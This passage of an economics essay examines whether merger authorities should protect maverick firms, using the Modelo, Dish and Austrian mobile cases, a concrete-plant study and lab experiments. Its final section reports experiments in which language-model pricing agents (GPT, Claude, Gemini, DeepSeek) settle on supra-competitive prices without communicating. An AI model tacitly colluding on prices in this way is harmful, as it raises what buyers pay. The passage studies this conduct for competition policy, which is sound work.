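Under the April 2013 settlement, Constellation also received Modelo's brewery at Piedras Negras in Mexico and perpetual US licences for the brands. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2013) calls the brewery Modelo's most technologically advanced. Constellation paid another $2.9 billion for the brewery and licences, Beverage Industry reports. ABI gave up an option to buy back into Crown. Constellation had to expand the brewery so that the company could compete "independent of a relationship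 to the Sellers", according to the court order reproduced in Constellation Brands' *Form 10-Q*.

Owning the brewery could also change the price Constellation wanted to charge. With the numbers from the price-cap example, an importer that pays 4 for beer that costs 2 to brew wants a price of 7, but would want 6 if it owned the brewery. It would want the lower price only if the brewery were big enough. If the importer still has to buy its last few cases from another supplier at 4, those cases determine whether a price cut is profitable, and it still prefers 7.

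The Piedras Negras brewery was at first too small to supply all the beer Constellation needed for the US market. In *Divestiture of US Business May Fail as a Merger Remedy* (2017), Wang, Mittelhammer and colleagues report that Constellation brewed 60 per cent of that beer in 2013, 55 per cent in 2014 and 50 per cent in 2015, and bought the rest from ABI. Using sales data from convenience stores and food-service outlets in 45 states, they found that the price of Mexican beer rose by about 30 cents per 24-pack, or roughly 1 per cent, soon after the deal. The brands that Constellation had bought also became more expensive relative to competing Mexican beer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the extra cost of buying from ABI. Delaprez reports that the published version of the study, *Is divestiture effective as a merger remedy in the U.S. beer industry?* (2023), also found a price increase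 for these brands.

A 1 per cent increase is modest, and much smaller than the increase Miller and colleagues predicted for Modelo's beers if ABI had kept them. Simple Model's *How Bud Light Lost the Top Spot* reports that Constellation made Modelo Especial the country's best-selling beer over the following decade, helped by a growing Hispanic population. The remedy clearly created a lasting competitor. It is less certain that the remedy preserved a maverick, because a popular brand can gain sales while its owner follows every price increase. To decide this, an official would need to know whether Constellation refused to match ABI's later price increases, and whether those increases then failed.

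### Dish as the fourth mobile carrier

In the Modelo case, the buyer took over a successful business. When T-Mobile and Sprint merged, the Justice Department instead tried to create a new carrier. It chose Dish, a satellite-television company that owned a lot of unused spectrum, and intended it to "grow to replace Sprint as an independent and vigorous competitor".

Under the terms reported in Brome's *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (2019), Dish would pay $1.4 billion for Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost brand, 9.3 million customers and 400 employees, and $3.6 billion for more spectrum. It could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. It promised regulators a 5G network capable of serving 70 per cent of the population by June 2023, with a penalty of up to $2.2 billion if it missed the deadline. T-Mobile and Sprint also had to make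 at least 20,000 cell sites and hundreds of shops available to Dish.

With its own network, Dish might have had much the same incentives as tele.ring, the Austrian operator with a nationwide network to fill and few customers to protect. In the earlier illustration, a small operator gained by cutting its monthly price from €30 to €27 because each new customer cost only €10 to serve. If the operator rents a rival's network and pays more than €12 a month for each new customer, the same cut loses money. Dish therefore had much less reason to be disruptive while it rented, and that would change only if it finished an expensive network. The coverage target did not guarantee disruption either, since a network can reach 70 per cent of the population and still have very few users.

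Dish took over Boost on 1 July 2020, and by early 2026 Boost had 7.5 million customers, nearly a fifth fewer than at the takeover. RCR Wireless's *EchoStar sell-off shows inefficiencies of exclusive spectrum* (2026) describes a network that was slower and harder to build than expected, few paying users, and growing pressure from lenders and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses spectrum.

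In August and September 2025 EchoStar, Dish's parent company, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The SpaceX sale later grew to $19.6 billion. EchoStar said it acted after the FCC's chairman told it to sell or risk losing its licences. *FCC approves EchoStar's spectrum sale to SpaceX/AT&T* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the FCC approved the sales in May 2026, on condition that EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for claims by former business partners. By then the FCC considered that EchoStar had not recently played a significant role in the wireless market, according to PhoneArena's *FCC delivers a win for wireless subscribers*.

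Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026) describes how the plan for a fourth carrier ended. Dish Wireless, the subsidiary that had built the network, filed for bankruptcy in June 2026. On 17 July a federal judge granted the Justice Department's request to end the obligation to operate a mobile network. The AT&T sale closed on 28 July, and EchoStar expects to complete the SpaceX sale in 2027. Boost still operates, but mainly on AT&T's network.

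| | Constellation | Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets in the remedy | A working brewery, perpetual brand licences and the rest of Crown | Sprint's prepaid customers, with terms for buying spectrum and sites |
| Intended role | Independent brewer of Modelo's beers for the US market | Fourth national carrier in place of Sprint |
| Early dependence on a rival | Bought 40 to 50 per cent of its US supply from ABI | Rented T-Mobile's network |
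| Required investment | A larger brewery | A new 5G network |
| Outcome | A large brewer with the best-selling US beer | A brand that relies mainly on AT&T's network |

Part of the difference is that Constellation could sell popular beer from the first day, while Dish had to build most of what it needed to be independent. The two owners also had different alternatives. Constellation had paid for a brewery and brands that earned money when people bought the beer. EchoStar held spectrum that other companies would buy for $42.6 billion whether or not Boost had customers, and a $2.2 billion penalty was small by comparison.

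Blocking the T-Mobile merger might not have preserved a fourth carrier, since Sprint was weak. But the judge who allowed the merger gave weight to Dish's promised entry, which has now failed. Some of the spectrum in Dish's sales to AT&T and SpaceX may still help customers, because AT&T has more capacity and SpaceX can use its share for mobile service from satellites and the ground. But neither sale gives Boost its own network.

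### What to ask a proposed buyer

An official should first ask what it will cost the buyer to serve one more customer, both on the day of the sale and after any supply contract ends. Average cost can be misleading, as it would have been for Constellation, which brewed some of its beer and bought the rest. If serving the extra customer costs the buyer as much as it would cost its rivals, a low average cost gives the buyer no reason to want a lower price. If the buyer's cost is low only because a merging company has agreed to supply it cheaply, the advantage may end with the contract.

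She also needs to compare the number of customers the buyer is taking over with the number it could add right away. A package with many customers and no spare capacity is the most likely to produce a firm that is content with high prices. She can ask the merging companies to add idle plant or unused spectrum to the package and keep some of the customers themselves.

If the buyer will depend on a rival for supply, the official should find out who sets the price, whether the rival can delay or refuse an order, and what the rival will learn from the orders. If Constellation had asked ABI for a large extra delivery before a holiday weekend, ABI could have guessed that a promotion was coming and prepared a response. Constellation would then have gained less from cutting its price, even if ABI delivered every case on time. A short contract with a fixed end date limits this problem, provided the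 buyer can realistically build its own supply by then.

The buyer's incentive to grow is the hardest thing to judge. The official can look at the plans the buyer wrote before it heard of the remedy, how it responded to earlier price increases, and whether it sells other products that a price cut would hurt. She should also work out what the buyer would earn from the business if it never won another customer. If it could make more by selling the assets to a rival than by using them, a deadline with a modest fine will not make it carry out the plan. The authority then needs either a different buyer or the power to veto a resale. If no suitable buyer wants the business, the authority should oppose the merger.

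## Testing the theory with experiments and post-merger prices

An authority that opposes the purchase of a maverick predicts that the deal will raise prices more than the purchase of an ordinary firm of the same size would. Researchers can check this prediction only against mergers that went ahead. Weinberg (2015), in *Appraisal of "Ex-Post Analysis of Two Mobile Telecom Mergers"*, notes that economists have studied a very small share of approved mergers between competitors.

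### What a fair test would compare

Suppose a researcher has petrol prices from many similar towns. Prices rose by five cents where the largest station bought a maverick with 10 per cent of sales, by two cents where it bought an ordinary station of the same size, and by one cent where no stations merged. An ordinary merger therefore adds one cent, and losing a maverick adds three more. Without data from the towns where the largest station bought an ordinary one, the researcher would find that buying a maverick adds four cents, but couldn't tell how much of that was because the station was a maverick.

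The researcher also has to identify the mavericks using evidence from before the mergers, and a low price alone is not enough. An unusually low price tends to rise towards the average whoever owns the firm, and this rise would look like an effect of the merger. Authorities also block or change the mergers that worry them most, so the purchases of mavericks that go through unchanged are probably the less harmful ones.

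Each available study supplies part of this comparison. Engel and Ockenfels, in *Maverick*, cite research on petrol prices in Ottawa and Vancouver, two cities where tacit coordination seemed equally feasible. Prices were much more dispersed and volatile in Ottawa, and the researchers traced this to a maverick. This is evidence about what a maverick does while it is in the market. Its rivals might behave differently after losing it, or another firm might take its place.

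### Rivalistic players in a laboratory market

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter decides who plays in which market, so authorities' choices can't distort the sample. Engel and Ockenfels ran such an experiment to test whether a person who likes beating others makes a market more competitive.

Participants first made 32 choices about dividing money between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those who always took the larger amount for themselves scored zero. Those who gave up money to help the partner had positive scores, and those who gave up money to leave the partner further behind had negative ones. Engel and Ockenfels call this last group rivalistic. Only 12 of the 88 people they scored were rivalistic, and nearly all of those were only mildly so.

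A few days later, the participants played a market game in groups of three. For ten rounds, two incumbents chose how much to sell while the third player watched the price and total output. She then joined them for another ten rounds. Nobody had any costs, and the price was 100 minus total output. If each player maximises her own profit, two sellers supply 33.3 units each and the price is 33.3, while three supply 25 each and the price is 25. Two sellers who colluded perfectly would supply 25 each at a price of 50. The entrant was rivalistic in nine groups, selfish in eleven and generous in eleven. The incumbents didn't know how the experimenters had chosen her.

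In theory, a rivalistic entrant should lower the price. If she cares half as much about her lead over each rival as about her own profit, and the incumbents know it, she sells 33.3 units and each of them cuts back to 22.2. The price falls from 25 to 22.2. She also earns 741, compared with 625 for an entrant who cares only about profit, because the incumbents produce less when they expect her to be aggressive.

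On average, however, the type of entrant made no difference. Rivalistic entrants sold slightly less than the incumbents they faced. Differences appeared only when Engel and Ockenfels accounted for how competitive each market had been before entry. If the incumbents had colluded perfectly, their regression implies a price of about 45 after a generous player enters and about 34 after a rivalistic one does. If each incumbent was already selling at least 31 units, a rivalistic entrant brought no extra competition.

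A selfish entrant lowered the price as much as a rivalistic one, to about 33. Engel and Ockenfels conclude that authorities should protect mavericks even when no profit motive explains their behaviour. I think their results support this only weakly, because selfish entrants had the same effect. The results do support the earlier advice to check first whether the other sellers could coordinate, since an aggressive entrant changed little where they were already competing.

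Incumbents facing a rivalistic entrant each sold about 2.4 units less than their earlier choices would have predicted, though this effect faded and was gone by the last round. Pairs who had previously chosen very similar quantities from round to round did not sell less. Engel and Ockenfels suggest that firms with a settled understanding are harder to disrupt. That may be so, but the finding comes from only nine groups.

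They also describe an earlier experiment by Li and Plott, who let eight bidders collude perfectly in auctions and then, for two rounds, secretly made two items worth more to some of them. Those bidders started competing, others retaliated, and a price war followed. After a while the bidders were colluding again. In that market, disruption depended on an incentive and ended not long after the incentive did, which is broadly consistent with Baker's account.

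Truth on the Market's *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020) argues that aggressive players in a different experiment, where players could merge, may just be confused. The low bidder there might be a "newbie" who hadn't understood the game, and about 80 per cent of sessions ended in monopoly anyway. The objection applies less to Engel and Ockenfels because they classified their players with a separate task, before anyone had seen the market.

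Their experiment studies what happens when a maverick enters a market, whereas a competition authority reviewing a merger needs to know what happens when one is lost. They added a stage in which the incumbents could pay the entrant to leave, but no buyouts occurred, as they had predicted. The experiment therefore cannot show what happens to prices after a maverick leaves.

### Concrete plants and their cheap neighbours

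In *Essays on Antitrust and Regulatory Economics*, a University of Maryland doctoral thesis, Kulick (2017) looked for mavericks among the targets of real mergers. He studied ready-mix concrete, which is nearly the same product everywhere. Industry standards require plants to deliver it within an hour and a half of mixing, so they compete only with others nearby. Every five years the US Census Bureau collects each plant's revenue, output and inputs, so Kulick could calculate its average price and productivity.

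Kulick's sample covers 1977 to 1992 and contains 1,980 observations, each recording how one plant changed over five years. In about 200 of them, a concrete producer had bought the plant, and in about 160 of those, the new owner had another plant in the same or an adjacent county. Kulick compared the changes at these plants with changes at others in the same region over the same years, after adjusting for earlier productivity, revenue, use of labour and materials, and local construction.

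At plants bought by a local competitor, prices rose by about 8 per cent and output fell by about 11 per cent, relative to other plants. Where the buyer had no plant nearby, prices barely changed. Kulick then separated out neighbouring plants that had not merged, since the mergers might have affected their prices too. The estimated price rise was then 11.3 per cent at the acquired plants and about 3 per cent at their neighbours. For mergers between concrete producers in general, he found price increases only after 1982, when federal policy began to grow more permissive. The increases were about 14 per cent for the most recent mergers and about 6 per cent for those completed a year or more earlier.

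Before the mergers, the concrete plants that local competitors bought charged about 5 per cent less than comparable plants and sold about 50 per cent more. Kulick reads this as evidence that buyers targeted mavericks. The higher sales make it unlikely that the plants charged less because their concrete was poor or because they were temporarily short of customers.

The evidence that the targets had charged low prices is weaker than it looks. Kulick finds the low price when considering only local mergers, giving larger plants more weight and controlling for productivity. In a simpler comparison that includes plants with distant buyers, the targets' prices had been less than 1 per cent below those of the other plants.

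The size of the merger effect also depends on what would have happened to the low prices without the merger. Kulick finds that prices rise 11.3 per cent after a local purchase, but only 6.9 per cent when he compares plants that started with the same price. The lower figure is right if low-priced plants would have returned to the average anyway, and the higher one is right if their prices would have stayed low. Kulick prefers the higher figure because he thinks these plants were mavericks, but a plant's low price in one census year doesn't show that the price would have stayed low.

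He also doesn't report whether prices rose more after purchases of cheap plants than after purchases of ordinary plants of the same size. His evidence suggests that local buyers favoured cheap plants and that prices rose after local purchases, but it doesn't establish that the first caused the second.

### Austrian prices after the tele.ring merger

T-Mobile's 2006 purchase of tele.ring in Austria, the European Commission's best-known maverick case, is a more direct test because officials had identified the maverick before the merger. In *Ex-post Analysis of Mobile Telecom Mergers*, Aguzzoni, Buehler and colleagues (2017) compared Austrian prices with those in up to twelve other European countries, from two years before the merger to two years after. Three of the five researchers worked for the Commission, which had approved the deal.

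Mobile tariffs combine monthly fees, free minutes and extra charges, so the researchers calculated what a customer with fixed habits would pay on each operator's four cheapest tariffs. For an average user in Austria, the cost fell from €26.26 a month before the merger to €16.43 after it. In the other countries, it fell from €26.50 to €19.44. If the Austrian cost had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about €19.26 after the merger. The actual cost was about 15 per cent lower than that.

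After further adjustments, Aguzzoni and colleagues estimate that the average user paid 13 per cent less in the first year and 18 per cent less in the second. But some Austrian prices had already been falling faster than those elsewhere. If that trend would have continued anyway, the estimated reduction for average users is only about 6 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero with these data. The estimates the researchers consider most reliable range from a 2 per cent fall to a 20 per cent fall.

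A maverick disappeared and prices did not rise, but this does not clearly count against the theory, because Aguzzoni and colleagues can estimate only the combined effect of the merger and its remedy, which gave some of tele.ring's assets to Hutchison and Orange. Perhaps tele.ring had never mattered much, or perhaps Hutchison took over its role, as the Commission had hoped. Hutchison's share of subscribers did grow from 3 per cent in 2006 to 12.6 per cent at the end of 2012.

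Aguzzoni and colleagues also studied T-Mobile's 2007 purchase of Orange in the Netherlands, which the Commission approved without a remedy. Dutch prices for heavier users rose by 10 to 15 per cent relative to other countries. The contrast with Austria could mean that the Austrian remedy worked, but the Dutch merger left three networks, compared with four in Austria, and followed another Dutch merger two years earlier.

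### Austrian prices after Hutchison bought Orange

In January 2013 Hutchison completed its purchase of Orange Austria, which combined the two companies that had received tele.ring's assets and reduced the number of networks from four to three. In a linked deal, Hutchison sold Orange's discount brand, Yesss!, to the market leader, A1.

The market shares in *Ex-post analysis of the merger between H3G Austria and Orange Austria* (2016), a study by the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR, imply that the two deals raised the HHI by about 600 points. T-Mobile had 24 per cent of subscribers in 2006 and tele.ring had 12 per cent, so their merger raised it by 576 points. However, prices rose after H3G and Orange merged, unlike after the T-Mobile merger.

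RTR used tariffs from 2011 to 2014 and ten control countries. It calculated prices for two types of customer, an average smartphone user and a "traditional" user who made half as many calls and used no data. The table shows the merger's estimated effect on each customer's price, in per cent.

| Method | Smartphone, year 1 | Smartphone, year 2 | Traditional, year 1 | Traditional, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
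| Compare with the control countries | −1.7 | +30.1 | −6.9 | +27.6 |
| Also assume that earlier trends continue | +24.2 | +90.2 | −5.7 | +31.3 |

RTR's third method combined the control countries into an artificial one whose prices before the merger closely matched Austria's. The estimated price rise over the whole period after the merger was 50.4 per cent for smartphone users and 22.3 per cent for traditional users.

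The estimates for traditional users are fairly close together, and these users' prices had moved in parallel with those abroad before the merger. For smartphone users, prices had not moved in parallel, so RTR discounted the 30 per cent estimate and reported a range of 50 to 90 per cent. I put little weight on the 90 per cent figure because it depends on an earlier difference in trends continuing in a straight line for two years. Aguzzoni and colleagues warn that such an assumption can make an estimate worse.

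The Austrian competition authority, BWB (2016), studied existing customers and found smaller price increases, of 14 to 20 per cent. This doesn't contradict RTR's figures, which cover only tariffs offered to new customers. Operators mostly change prices by introducing new tariffs, so the change reaches existing customers later. However, BWB had objected to both deals, and RTR had been very critical of them.

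The remedy explains part of the timing. Hutchison's commitment to provide spectrum and other help to any company willing to build a fourth network never took effect. Hutchison had also agreed to let up to 16 virtual operators, which sell mobile service without a network of their own, use up to 30 per cent of its network's capacity. The first, UPC, started only in December 2014, after RTR's last price observation. RTR therefore measured the merger's effect on prices with almost none of the remedy in place, which nobody could do for the tele.ring merger.

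More virtual operators entered the market in 2015, and the established companies responded to their cheaper offers. RTR's *Price increases caused by mergers were followed by price decreases* (2016) reports that prices were falling again, though some were still above pre-merger levels. This suggests the remedy worked, but late. In 2006, by contrast, the assets had gone to companies that were already competing.

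The 2013 merger raised the share of subscribers that Hutchison, tele.ring's intended successor, had to protect from 12.6 to 24 per cent, but it also gave Hutchison Orange's network. Neither Austrian authority measured whether Hutchison's spare capacity grew by more or less than its customer base, so the price rise can't show whether Hutchison had lost its reason to cut prices and the market had lost another maverick.

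### Coordination, unilateral effects or costs

A price rise after a merger may come from coordination, a unilateral effect, higher costs, or investment. If the merged firm raises its price unilaterally, its rivals should raise theirs by less and gain some of its customers. If firms are coordinating, the rivals should raise their prices by about as much as the merged firm, even though they could win customers by holding back. If higher costs are responsible, prices should rise wherever those costs rise, including in markets without a merger. If investment is responsible, service should improve.

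Kulick rules out higher costs fairly convincingly. Productivity at the acquired plants rose by about 6 per cent, which he estimates should have lowered prices by 1 to 2 per cent. After 1982, plants bought by companies outside the concrete business also became more productive, and their prices fell by nearly 8 per cent. Better service is also an unlikely explanation, since customers bought less concrete from the acquired plants.

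Kulick can't separate the other two explanations, a unilateral effect and coordination, as clearly. Prices rose 3 per cent at neighbouring plants and 11 per cent at the acquired plants, which looks more like a unilateral effect than full coordination. But a unilateral effect should also increase the neighbours' sales, and Kulick's estimates of those sales are too imprecise to show whether they rose.

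For Austria, the argument about costs concerns an expensive radio frequency auction in October 2013, just before the year in which prices rose most. In standard theory, money a company has already spent on a licence shouldn't affect its most profitable price. RTR nevertheless repeated its calculations with the auction costs included, and still found that prices rose significantly compared with those in the control countries.

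The argument about investment is harder to dismiss. The industry body GSMA argues in *Assessing the impact of mobile consolidation on innovation and quality* (2017) that savings from a merger can take time to reach customers and that authorities should look at network quality and coverage as well as price. The economic consultancy Compass Lexecon (2023) reviewed mergers that reduced four networks to three and concluded that they had limited effects on prices, if any, and appeared to have raised quality.

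Much of this disagreement comes from how each side measures price. Compass Lexecon relies partly on revenue per gigabyte, while RTR keeps the customer's usage fixed. Suppose a customer pays €20 a month for one gigabyte and, two years later, €24 for four. Her bill has risen by 20 per cent, but revenue per gigabyte has fallen by 70 per cent. If she wanted the extra data, she may well be better off, and RTR's method would not capture that. Otherwise, the fall in revenue per gigabyte doesn't benefit her. Data use was growing quickly with or without mergers, so a study that uses revenue per gigabyte needs control countries at least as much as RTR did.

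None of these Austrian estimates can distinguish coordination from a unilateral effect, because they average across operators. The beer researchers could go further because they also estimated demand and costs. With the Austrian tariff data, a researcher could start with T-Mobile, the only network operator outside both of the linked deals. If its prices rose much less than Hutchison's and it gained customers, the merger probably had a unilateral effect. If T-Mobile matched each of Hutchison's increases within weeks, even though it had spare capacity and could have won customers by waiting, coordination would be the better explanation.

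## Pricing algorithms as mavericks

Many sellers now let software set their prices. Researchers can run an experiment with this software that they can't run with companies. They can replace one seller's program with a different one, leave the others unchanged, and see whether prices fall.

### How software sets a price

The simplest pricing software follows fixed rules, such as staying one cent below a rival. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, retailers often run it once a day or once an hour so that prices reflect recent sales, stock levels and other news.

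A learning algorithm finds its own rule by trial and error. Researchers have mostly studied Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation, usually defined by last period's prices. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry for the new situation).

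Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old entry is 5.00. If the program earns 0.30 and the best entry for the new situation is 5.40, the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.40), or about 5.06. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes picks a price at random to learn about the others.

A seller based on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, needs no such training. Each period the model receives written instructions, recent prices and sales, and often its own earlier notes, and outputs a price.

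### High prices without coordination

Researchers often summarise the outcome with a collusion index,

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ their profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ their profit if they jointly charged the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion.

A high index doesn't prove that the sellers have learned to coordinate. In simulations from *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), programs that often experimented at random scored higher only because they picked high prices more often. A low index can also mislead, because sellers that price far above the monopoly level lose so many customers that their profits look competitive.

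A better test is to force one program to undercut the others for a period. If the others cut their prices enough to make the undercutting unprofitable, and prices later recover, the programs have learned something like the punishment in the incentive constraint. Researchers can also erase the programs' memory, so that they cannot punish undercutting, or set δ to zero, so that future punishment does not affect their choices. Prices should then become competitive.

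### Learning algorithms with unequal costs

Calvano and co-authors ran these tests in 2020, in a market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) later reused for language models. Two Q-learning sellers offered slightly different products at a unit cost of 1. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. After hundreds of thousands of periods, the collusion index averaged 0.85. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and the cut was unprofitable for the first seller in more than 95 per cent of cases. Sellers without memory priced almost competitively.

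Giving one seller lower costs did not turn it into a maverick. When its cost was half its rival's, the index fell only to 0.76, and when its cost was a quarter of its rival's, to 0.71. Coordination raised the high-cost seller's profit by a larger proportion than the low-cost seller's. This finding and the earlier result that a low-cost seller needs a larger market share before it will coordinate can both hold, because δ was 0.95. Two sellers with equal costs could have sustained the monopoly price in this market with a δ of only about 0.40, so the low-cost seller could face a much stricter constraint and still meet it. Unequal costs may be a bigger obstacle to collusion for people than for algorithms. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites an experiment in which human participants with unequal costs could not sustain collusion without communicating.

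An unfamiliar rival was more disruptive. When Calvano and co-authors paired each trained program with a new rival, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. A newcomer that keeps learning may therefore disrupt coordination only briefly.

Critics doubt that firms would use such programs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes another objection, that a sensible firm will choose different software if a rival can exploit a Q-learning program while it trains.

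### One adopter among German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no list of the stations that adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that choose to adopt may differ from those that don't, the researchers used decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations.

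Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Weaker competition is a more likely explanation than better demand forecasting by the software, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that in markets with two stations, the average margin didn't change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The published paper reports that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted it.

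This is the nearest thing to a field test of an algorithmic maverick, since one station without the software was enough to prevent the increase. But that station may have had no reason of its own to refuse higher prices. Many German stations bought their software from a single supplier, a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024). *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses how such a supplier could become the hub of coordination among its customers. The station without the software might then have kept margins down only because it was not a customer. Either way, an official should worry about a merger that would lead the last station without the software to adopt it.

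### Language-model sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues showed that software can reach high prices without long training. They instructed two language-model sellers, in plain language, to maximise long-run profit. The models could not communicate and had no information about how demand worked, and nothing indicated to them that their rival was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that the main experiment used GPT-4 and lasted 300 periods.

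Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the seller should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level and led the model to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether that reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a session and replaced the model's notes with ones that recommended avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices.

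The August 2026 revision of their paper reports that high prices also emerged with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the sellers used different kinds of agent. Other experiments suggest that the result for different kinds of agent depends on how the agents differ.

### Changing one seller of two

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one feature at a time in the same two-seller market. They mainly used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and repeated some tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The instructions gave patient sellers a δ of 0.95 and impatient sellers a δ of zero. The table shows average prices, except in the Q-learning rows, which show the lower of the two final prices.

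| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one doesn't | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| One larger model, one smaller | 1.78 | not tested |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | not tested |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | not tested |

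With DeepSeek-R1, an impatient seller removed more than half of the price increase. In one typical run, it settled at a price of 1.60 and its patient rival at 1.65. The demand formula implies that the impatient seller earned about 0.30 per period and the patient one about 0.26. Both earned more than the 0.22 they would have made under ordinary competition, but less than the 0.33 each would have made if both had been patient.

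The seller that couldn't see its rival's prices had the same incentives as before, but it could neither notice an invitation to raise prices nor punish a price cut. In a typical run, its price stayed near 1.60, and its better-informed rival settled on a price just below that.

When a larger model (32 billion parameters) was paired with a smaller one (14 billion), the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. Prices took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for two large models, but ended up almost as high.

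Keppo and colleagues also conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevents sustained coordination. But they ended their experiment after 1,000 periods, and Calvano's Q-learning programs needed much longer to recover after changing partners. The low prices Keppo and colleagues found may be partly a temporary effect of facing an unfamiliar rival.

The results with GPT-5-mini are less encouraging for buyers. An impatient seller lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.00, which is still above the monopoly price of 1.92. Two impatient GPT-5-mini sellers charged close to cost, far below the competitive price, so the model responded to the instruction about patience, but not as theory predicts. Each test had only five runs, compared with ten for DeepSeek-R1.

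Instructing two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion reduced the price to 1.04. Both sellers received the instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether one seller that had it could restrain a rival that didn't.

### Four models in one market

Sellers may still coordinate even if they buy their software from different companies. *Institutional AI* (2026) paired models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in a market where sellers chose quantities. According to Lee's summary, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of identical ones.

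Lee then ran a larger test with four sellers, using the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek with their reasoning switched off or minimized. Lee ran each kind of market 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Model that earned most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
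| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | DeepSeek |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | DeepSeek |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | Claude |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | Claude |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | Gemini |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | DeepSeek |
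| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | Claude |

DeepSeek looks like a maverick among Claude sellers. Replacing two of four Claude sellers with DeepSeek lowered the average price from 1.91 to 1.56, and the DeepSeek sellers earned more than the remaining Claude ones. Lee reports no statistically significant effect for this mixture, but that test compares it with the average of an all-Claude and an all-DeepSeek market. The all-Claude market is a better baseline for testing whether DeepSeek disrupts coordination among Claude sellers, and the uncertainty ranges for the mixed and all-Claude markets don't overlap.

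Among Gemini sellers, however, DeepSeek joined in the collusion. The collusion index stayed about the same, and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by charging slightly less. Buyers still paid less than in the all-Gemini market, partly because four of the all-Gemini runs got stuck at a price of 3.00.

The opening prices help to explain the difference. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices generally fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude rarely changed theirs. DeepSeek brought the price down a long way before Claude's price settled, but Gemini started and settled at a higher price. Whether a program acts as a maverick therefore depends on its rivals as well as its own behaviour.

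GPT disrupted markets in another way, by continually adjusting its price. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the other 120. But unstable prices could still be high. When GPT was paired with Gemini, they averaged almost exactly the monopoly price. GPT also earned less than its partner in every pairing, so a firm using it would have good reason to switch to another model. A maverick is more likely to last if it profits from being different, as DeepSeek did.

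The high prices in these markets may be less stable than they look. Once prices had settled, a Gemini seller responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 per cent. If three sellers keep charging the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period by charging 1.50. A more capable program might discover this and keep undercutting, though rivals might respond more often to a cut that large. Most mixed markets in the test had two copies of each model, so the test provides little evidence about one different seller facing three identical ones.

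### When a faster seller raises prices for everyone

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, observed that some online retailers change their prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. In their model, this difference in speed can raise prices even though the firms do not collude.

The two-seller market that Calvano and co-authors used shows how this works. Suppose one seller sets its price each morning, and the other replies a minute later with whatever price earns it the most that day. The slow seller gains little from a low price, because the fast one will adjust before most customers arrive. The slow seller does best by charging about 1.64, and the fast one replies with about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns about 6 per cent more than under ordinary competition, and the fast one about 32 per cent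 more.

An official who looks for low prices could mistake the fast seller for a maverick. It charges less than its rival and makes 59 per cent of the sales, but its quick replies keep both sellers' prices up.

These prices are close to the 1.65 and 1.60 that the patient and impatient sellers charged in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. The patient seller may just have learned how its rival responded. If so, much of the remaining price increase would not be due to coordination.

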